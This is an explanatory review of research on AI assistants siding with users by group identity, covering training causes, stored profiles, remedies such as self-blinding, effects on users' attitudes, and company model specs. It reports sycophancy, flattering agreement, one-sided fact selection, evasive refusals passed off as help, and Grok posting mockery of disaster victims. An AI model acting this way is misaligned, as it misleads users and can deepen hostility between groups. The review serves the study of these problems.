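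*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how such a preference could spread through a model's behaviour. Training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose 40% of the answers a model would give a Reds supporter take the Reds' side, but 60% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training the model to score well will then make it side with the supporter more often.

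Whether raters favour agreement depends on the raters and the question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three collections of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. An AI judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user's claim. The table shows how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

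| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter, because the overall preference for agreement is small and often appears where agreement is appropriate. For side-taking, the row on contested moral claims matters more than the average, because it covers questions such as who was to blame for a brawl. Raters in two of the three collections clearly leaned towards agreement on such claims, though the small figures for Community Alignment suggest that this lean isn't inevitable. The researchers did not train a model on these choices,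 so the table shows what training might reward but not how it would change a model's behaviour.

AI raters can reward agreement too. In the same study, Claude Opus wrote scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used each set of rules to train a copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and trained another copy with rules that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained for the opposites, and the gap had grown throughout training. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.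 The experiment shows that well-meant scoring rules can increase agreement, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Adding a stored profile

*From Preference Data to Personalization* also tested what happens after training, when an assistant loads a profile of its user. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented person and containing a claim that an assistant should not simply endorse. Fourteen models answered each message with no profile, with that person's profile, or with someone else's.

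| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both profiles raise agreement equally | Any personal detail makes the model more agreeable |
| Only the matching profile raises agreement | The content of the profile matters |
| The mismatched profile lowers agreement | The model follows the profile when it conflicts with the message |
| Neither profile changes agreement | The model relies on the message alone |

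The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while the mismatched profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile's content. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

This isn't yet evidence of loyalty to a group. A matching profile can make a claim seem more credible or relevant, for instance by showing that someone complaining about hospital rotas is a nurse. The mismatched profile described a different person, who may not have belonged to a rival group. A closer test would be to send a Reds supporter's complaint once with a Reds profile and once with an otherwise identical Blues profile.

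Some of the effect of personal context does not depend on who the user is. A long conversation full of personal content raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation came from a different person. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points.

The tone of the message mattered more than any of this. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% of those that signalled a lot. Committed partisans may often sound closed to disagreement, so an assistant could give in to them because of their tone rather than their group.

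Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that a profile can also make a model more critical. They tested nine models with and without profiles listing an invented user's age, education, personality and similar traits. An AI judge compared each pair of answers, so a score of 50% means the profile made no difference.

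When users asked for personal advice, the judge found the answer with a profile more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs. In debates, where the user agreed or disagreed with an argument the model had just made, the answer with a profile was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. For posts from people whom a Reddit forum had blamed for a conflict, profiles made the answers more emotionally supportive but did not change how the models assigned responsibility (50%).

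Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a debate partner can use them to find common ground. But the two tests used different questions and measured different things, so the role may not be the cause. Openness is also partly a matter of tone. In ten-round debates with one model, a profile alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often. Arguments that drew on the invented user's personal experience did, and the odds of the model abandoning its position were about 2.4 times those for generic arguments.

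None of the profiles listed a party, nationality or club. The Reddit result comes closest to the question of who was to blame for the fighting. In that result, the profile changed the tone but not the verdict.

### Pleasing the user or continuing the text

Side-taking might instead come from learning to predict text, without any reward for agreement. Text that introduces a conservative usually continues with conservative opinions, so a model might produce them after "As a conservative Republican" even if it has no tendency to please the person asking. If this explanation is right, base models should already take sides.

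Yang and colleagues looked for side-taking at each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. One of their tests used invented biographies from Perez and colleagues, with questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The table shows the percentage of the time each model sided with the user, where 50% is neutral.

| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Released version |
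|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

All three base models sided with the user well over half the time, as the text-continuation account predicts. Later training added roughly 20 points, but preference training contributed little of this except in Tülu 3. OLMo 3's largest increase came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Across this test and two others, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were at least 92% of their scores after it.

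These results don't fully rule out human raters as a cause. Other AI models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so a tendency to agree could have passed from one model to the next. The figures also combine politics with the other two subjects, and many of the biographies state the user's opinion as well as their background.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) help to separate the two accounts in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, although they used factual questions and no rival groups. They first measured how firmly a model holds its answer by calculating its lead, log p(own) − log p(suggested), where p(own) is the probability the model gives its own answer and p(suggested) is the probability it gives the answer a user suggests. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead, and the model can switch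 to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 1.5 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 2. A model with a large lead can therefore keep its answer even when users' suggestions reduce its lead as much as they reduce any other model's.

Every base model moved towards a suggestion placed before the question. Much of this shift required no deference, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved models at least half as far as a professor's claim that the answer was B. Group labels might work similarly, by making the words and opinions associated with a group more likely to appear.

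When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. If the user named an alternative, the further-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question. Text continuation alone doesn't explain why the further-trained models gave in more often. Preference training wasn't always the cause either, since it made Tülu 3 less likely to give in.

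Some results on group identity also support the text-continuation explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 shifted by about the same amount whether a German politician was its user or its assigned persona, and training small models on partisan tweets was enough to make them hostile to an out-group. Other results are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.5 followed its users' views on abortion but not the views on guns that usually go with them, whereas text in a conservative's voice would normally be conservative on both. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a model playing a conservative still moved left for a left-wing user, so the user's identity had an effect separate from the model's assigned voice.

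The two accounts are compatible. Predicting text probably teaches a model which opinions go with which group, and later training affects how readily it applies them to the person asking. Predicting text could also teach a model to adjust its answers to its listener, because people do this in the conversations it learns from. To test this, researchers could give a base model a transcript in which a Republican questions a neutral official. If the official's answers moved to the right, the model would have learned to adjust its answers from text, before anyone rewarded it for doing so.

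### Changing the training

None of the studies of remedies described here tested one on a dispute between rival groups, so their results show only what might work.

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Wei and colleagues used generated training examples to teach models that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. This early approach need not reduce useful personalisation, because the assistant can still use a profile for other purposes. But the examples need a correct answer, and many disputes between groups don't have one that both sides accept.

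Changing what raters reward had a small effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Scoring rules that favoured the opposite of supportiveness, empathy and similar qualities lowered inappropriate agreement to 36.9%, compared with 37.9% for neutral rules. An assistant trained to be unsupportive would probably be less pleasant to use, which is a large drawback for a reduction of one percentage point. The researchers instead suggest rebalancing the human choices so that they don't reward agreement where an answer should correct the user.

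*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a more precise correction. It picks the model closest to what preference training usually produces, among those no more sycophantic than the model was before that training. This would keep preference training from increasing sycophancy, but it would leave in place everything the model had learned earlier, which is most of the problem if Yang and colleagues are right.

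Developers can also adjust a finished model's internal state. Yang and colleagues found a direction in that state that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that disagree, and pushed the three models away from agreement. On 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs, OLMo 3's average sycophancy score fell from 27 to 16 out of 100. The falls for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 were about half as large and could be due to chance. The answers remained coherent, but the researchers didn't check whether the models still made good use of harmless personal details. Stronger adjustments can ruin an answer. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, pushing harder towards a user's group eventually produced replies containing only the group's name.

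### Telling the model to ignore the user

A much easier remedy is to instruct the assistant not to take sides. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 60 invented disputes between individuals, such as flatmates and neighbours. Every prompt contained both parties' full accounts, and they changed only the order of the accounts and which one was "my side".

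GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both favoured the user. Labelling a party as the user raised support for that party by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen, on the same log-odds scale that Bladon and Bent used. These effects are very large, but the models had to answer with one word, "You" or "Them", whereas a full reply would leave room for a compromise.

The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's preference for the user stayed above 11 with all three instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.9 against the user, so an assistant with that instruction might blame the Reds because a Reds supporter had asked. The other two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's preference for the user to between 2.5 and 6.6.

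Telling a model to answer as if it didn't know something can even make its answers worse. In a second experiment, models made decisions about matters such as loans and promotions, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. When the prompt included both details, GPT-4.1's log-odds differed by an average of 3.9 from those it gave without them. When the researchers told it to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, the average difference rose to 9.2.

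### Hiding the user from the model

Removing the information worked better. In what Christian and Mazor call self-blinding, a model sends a question to a copy of itself that has no access to the conversation. For the disputes, the researchers prepared this question themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The original model, which still had the information about which party was the user, then received the copy's verdict and gave the final answer.

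GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, and both models favoured the user much less than with instructions alone. Some bias remained, because both accepted the verdict more often when it favoured the user (83% versus 76% for GPT-4.1). Christian and Mazor describe the models' rejection of blind verdicts as knowing or intentional sycophancy, but the models may simply have responded to the words "my side" as they did before. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the blind verdict directly.

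Self-blinding takes extra computing and makes the user wait longer. It could lose little useful personalisation, because the assistant needs to hide the user's identity only while reaching a verdict and can still use it to choose examples or explain unfamiliar terms. Christian and Mazor didn't measure this loss.

Rival groups would also be harder to hide than the parties in these disputes. When the models wrote their own blind questions about loans and promotions, they usually left out explicit mentions of gender but often kept "he" or "she" (GPT-4.1 in 18% to 33% of cases, Qwen in 65% to 78%). The word "we" could just as easily reveal that a user supports the Reds. The models also rarely used the method unprompted in the disputes, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed.

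Leaving out the stored profile is simpler, and would undo the 7.0-point average rise in inappropriate agreement that *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports. The benefit would be large for GPT-4o Mini and almost zero for Claude 4.6 Opus. Placing about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated technical conversation between the profile and the question also helped, reducing the average rise to 3.9 points. Neither change would help if the user names their club in the question itself.

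Removing every profile would make assistants less convenient, since they would no longer know, for example, which "Giants" a user follows. The researchers suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for correction or disagreement, but they didn't measure how much less useful this would make the assistant. The assistant would also have to recognize those tasks, for example by distinguishing a question about who started a fight from a request for the team's roster.

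## What siding with users does to them, and when it is defensible

How much usefulness a developer should give up to prevent side-taking depends partly on how one-sided answers affect readers. The best evidence comes from experiments on related answers that either excuse the user in a personal quarrel or confirm the user's opinion on a political issue.

### Flattery in personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants described a real conflict from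 their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical model for eight turns.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
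| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

After a critical reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the effect.

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". A warm tone did not change the replies' effect on people's judgement of the conflict. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

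Of the three experiments, the live chat is the closest to ordinary use, and its effects were the smallest. Its sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did, so the flattery was realistic. But none of the experiments had a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. They compared flattery with criticism instead, so the differences in the table combine any harm from flattery with any benefit from criticism.

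The quarrels in these experiments were also between individuals. An assistant that excuses a Reds supporter for charging the police might have a similar effect, but the supporter would have thousands of fellow fans to agree with, and the experiments can't show how that would change the effect.

### One-sided facts and political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm or challenge the participant's view, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019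 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer found that the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Nearly half of the difference in extremity between the two chatbots therefore came from disagreement making attitudes more moderate. This is a reason to suspect that the effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also larger because they compared affirmation with criticism.

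The GPT-4o chatbot with no instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The experiments show what flattery can do when researchers ask for it, but not that every ordinary political chat has the same effect. The changes were also small and followed brief conversations. Months of conversation with an assistant that remembers its user could have a larger effect, or people could get used to the flattery and discount it.

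After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants were also more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They generally saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Asking users whether an assistant is fair is therefore a poor way to detect side-taking, because the users it sides with may be the least likely to notice.

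The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Each chatbot either agreed or disagreed with the user, and either gave facts for its position or gave none. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes if the chatbot agreed with them than if it disagreed. Without facts, there was no difference. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive the change in attitudes.

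True facts can have this effect if an assistant selects them to suit the user. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether the Blues or the Reds started the fighting, then learns three facts, each twice as likely to be true if the Blues started it as if the Reds did. The odds that the Blues started it rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%. If three equally strong facts point to the Reds, someone who hears all six should return to even odds. But if an assistant gives each side's supporters only the three facts that favor their side, both can end up 89% sure of opposite conclusions.

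*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that when people mistake selected facts for a fair sample, evidence chosen to fit their beliefs makes them more certain without bringing them closer to the truth. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, models left out one side's facts more often when they had information about the user's political group or opinion. Assistants therefore select facts in the way that seems to influence attitudes most.

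### Feelings towards the other side

Neither set of experiments directly measured hostility between rival communities. Someone can become more certain of their views on gun control without coming to dislike people who disagree. Two studies from 2026 measured feelings towards the rival party, but in both the chatbot played a party supporter.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party before and after the conversation. At the start, they rated their own party an average of 47.5 points higher than the other.

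The chatbot that shared the user's party and opinion most resembles an assistant that takes its user's side. Compared with people who talked to that chatbot, those who talked to one that supported the other party but shared their opinion ended with a 5.3-point smaller gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other. This was mainly because they felt 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. A chatbot that supported the user's party but disagreed with the user reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt cooler towards their own party, and they did not feel much warmer towards the other.

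Every participant talked to one of the four chatbots, so the experiment can't show that the agreeing partisan chatbot made people more hostile. It may have had no effect while the other three made people less hostile. When Kim and colleagues surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had disappeared. People were also less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations, which again suggests that users may not choose the assistant that is better for relations between groups.

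*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) included controls with no political content. In one of its five studies, Democrats spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that played a typical Republican, debating cats and dogs with a chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. They then rated their warmth towards Republicans from 0 to 100. The average was 29.2 after the conversation with the "Republican" and about 17 after either of the other activities.

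In another study, people chose between spending three minutes talking to a real supporter of the other party and three minutes thinking about their own death. After a chat with a bot from the other side, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. Most of the added warmth faded within a week.

The chatbots represented their groups imperfectly. The one playing a Republican understated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products, but Democrats had underestimated this even more, so their beliefs still became more accurate. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that information distinguished these conversations from the control chats more than friendliness did. This fits the finding that selected facts change political attitudes, and suggests that an assistant may do harm by leaving out the other side's case, even if it never insults anyone.

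No one seems to have published an experiment that gives supporters of rival groups an answer that sides with them, a balanced answer or no answer, and then measures how they treat the rival. Researchers could run one about the fighting between the Reds and the Blues. Each supporter would afterwards rate both sets of fans and divide money between them, as participants did in Tajfel and Turner's experiments. Comparison with the supporters who received no answer would show whether siding with users increases hostility or merely fails to reduce it.

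### When adapting to a group is acceptable

One reason to let an assistant adapt to its user's group is ordinary courtesy. Irish nationalists usually call Northern Ireland's second city Derry, while unionists usually call it Londonderry. An assistant that uses the user's name for the city communicates better without contradicting anyone. It can also explain an unfamiliar law with examples from the user's country. Such adaptations change how the assistant presents an answer but need not change the answer's claims.

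A more ambitious argument for siding with users appeals to pluralism. Timoneda notes that research on pluralistic alignment (how an AI system should serve people with differing values) starts from the fact that the public doesn't share a single set of preferences for a system to follow. An answer about abortion isn't neutral just because everyone gets the same one, and if it leaned towards one party, the other party's supporters could reasonably object. Giving each user an answer based on their own values may look fairer.

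An assistant can respect several sets of values without guessing which one the user holds. On abortion, for example, it could explain to every user what follows from giving priority to the fetus and what follows from giving priority to the woman's choice. Users can also state their values and ask the assistant to reason from them. Both approaches show the user which assumptions lead to which conclusion. An assistant that gives conservatives the conservative conclusion and liberals the liberal one, each time as its own judgement, hides the fact that the conclusion depends on those assumptions.

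The objection to inferring a user's values from a group label is that it treats the user as a typical member of the group. In tests by Fu and colleagues, some models followed the label over the opinion the user had just stated. This fails the user by the standard of the argument from pluralism, because it replaces the user's own values with the group's.

A further objection is that users can't see the unequal treatment, because, as Timoneda points out, it appears only when different users' conversations are compared. By contrast, a newspaper's slant is the same for all its readers, so critics can quote it and argue about it.

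Timoneda also explains why developers find this hard to settle. A direct answer about abortion or secession can be quoted as the company's position. An agreeable answer avoids that problem but means telling different people different things, which may look like manipulation once someone notices. A refusal avoids both problems but is less helpful. Refusing every political question would end most side-taking, but people who wanted to learn something would get no answer.

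### A joke, a speech and a massacre

Suppose a Reds supporter asks for a joke about the Blues before a match. The supporter mentions the club because it matters to the request, and a Blues supporter can ask for a joke about the Reds. Neither joke has to contain a factual claim, so an assistant can write both without contradicting itself. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, since agreement without facts affected participants' enjoyment more than their attitudes, but it didn't test jokes or hostility.

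This defence covers banter that the user wants and that the target could shrug off. It doesn't cover a jibe that the assistant adds when a Reds supporter asks only for train times, because plenty of supporters don't hate their rivals. It also doesn't cover mockery of the dead. Grok's posts about Hillsborough and Munich would have been no better if Grok had abused both clubs equally, because equal treatment prevents favouritism but doesn't make abuse acceptable.

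A debate speech can legitimately be much more one-sided. If a student has to argue that Catalonia should leave Spain, the assistant should select the best arguments for independence and omit the best ones against it. The student knows that the speech is one-sided because that was the assignment. The facts in it must still be true, and the student should get an equally good speech for staying in Spain on request. The quality of either speech should not depend on whether the student is Catalan.

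One-sided writing may still influence the person who asked for it. Cheng and colleagues found that knowing a reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect, so knowing that a speech is one-sided may not fully protect the user either. This risk would be a poor reason to refuse the speech, but it does support offering the opposing case as well, perhaps as preparation for the other team's arguments.

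The third request is a question about who committed the Srebrenica genocide. The assistant should tell both a Serb and a Bosniak that Bosnian Serb forces did. It can give more background to someone who knows little about the war and speak gently to someone who lost a relative there. It shouldn't leave the perpetrators until the last paragraph or call the killings "alleged" for either reader. The arguments for adaptation don't support changing the facts, because both users are asking about the same event.

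In many cases of wartime violence, investigators haven't established who was responsible. An assistant should then express the same degree of doubt to both sides. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that one country's army carried out an attack, telling that country's citizens that "nobody knows" and telling its enemies that the army "almost certainly" did it would be taking sides, even though each phrase might pass as a loose summary of the evidence.

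The question of who started the fighting between the Reds and the Blues is an intermediate case between the speech and the massacre. The answer depends partly on who did what and partly on how much provocation excuses. An assistant should give the same facts to a Reds supporter and a Blues supporter. People can reasonably disagree about how much provocation excuses, but an assistant has no good reason to change its judgement because the user supports the Reds.

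### OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's constitution

In July 2026, Timoneda checked the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness. Neither stated how a system should treat a user whose political identity it had inferred.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want.

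In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the new guidance as requiring a model to adjust to what it knows about the user, without overgeneralising from this or letting it override the details of the request. This would count against assuming that a Republican holds every Republican opinion. According to another passage in the spec, a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. An assistant that guesses a user's opinion from their party and answers accordingly comes close to doing that.

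These rules still leave room for side-taking. An assistant could infer a user's politics correctly, without overgeneralising, and then choose facts to match. Mowshowitz also reports that the model should, where possible, work its knowledge of the user into the answer silently or naturally. That makes sense for a roster of the San Francisco Giants, but on a political question, silent adaptation prevents the user from noticing unequal treatment. It is unconfirmed whether the October text contains a more specific rule about an inferred party, nationality or religion.

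OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise would rule out a hidden instruction to favour one side, but it doesn't cover a tendency the model picked up in training.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*. Anthropic uses this January 2026 document in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't welcome it. Following these defaults, Claude would give a Serb and a Bosniak the same account of Srebrenica. But the defaults mainly distinguish contested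 questions from those with clear evidence, and only imply that Claude should treat users equally.

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not fully follow these documents. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

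The public doesn't fully agree with the rules either. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with those of a model applying the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity as a principle, but political content was one of the areas of disagreement. People may want an objective assistant and still disagree about whether a particular answer is objective.

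### Even-handed towards requests, or towards users?

Fortune reports that Anthropic's post came out as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against what it called "woke AI". The post describes an evaluation in which a model receives paired prompts requesting opposing positions, such as one essay for stricter gun laws and another against them. A grader model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful. This is a good test of the debate speech, because it penalises an assistant that writes three careful pages for one side and a perfunctory paragraph for the other.

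The result depends partly on the grader. Anthropic mainly used Claude but also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a student who asks for a speech and gets only a polite remark about how complex the issue is has in effect been refused.

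*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives scores for newer models. The last column shows how often the model added caveats or counterarguments when the user had asked for one side.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Volunteered opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
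| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

The researchers also trained a model to be more consistent, which raised its even-handedness from 82% to 98% and reduced its refusals from 4% to zero. Uneven help with opposing requests therefore seems fairly easy to correct.

But the evaluation varies the request and not the user, so a model can do well on it and still side with its users. GPT-5.5 scored 90%, yet in Timoneda's conversations the same model leaned towards union with unionists and towards independence with independence supporters. To see how this can happen, suppose a grader scores speeches for the Reds and the Blues from 0 to 10.

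| Who asks | Speech for the Reds | Speech for the Blues |
|---|---|---|
| User who mentions no club | 8 | 8 |
| Reds supporter | 8 | 5 |
| Blues supporter | 5 | 8 |

A test that uses only anonymous requests would produce only the first row, where the two speeches score the same. Averaging over all three users would also hide the unequal treatment, since both columns average 7. To detect it, researchers have to calculate the gap between the speeches separately for each supporter and subtract one gap from the other: (8 − 5) − (5 − 8) = 6. A model that helped both supporters equally with both speeches would score zero.

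Developers could add this comparison to their tests by running every pair of requests once for each kind of user. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer models that flatter them. The same incentive applies to side-taking. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits before a model is released. An audit would also need questions about facts and blame, because a company could make its assistant equally good at writing speeches for both clubs without stopping it from telling each club's supporters that the other club started the fight.
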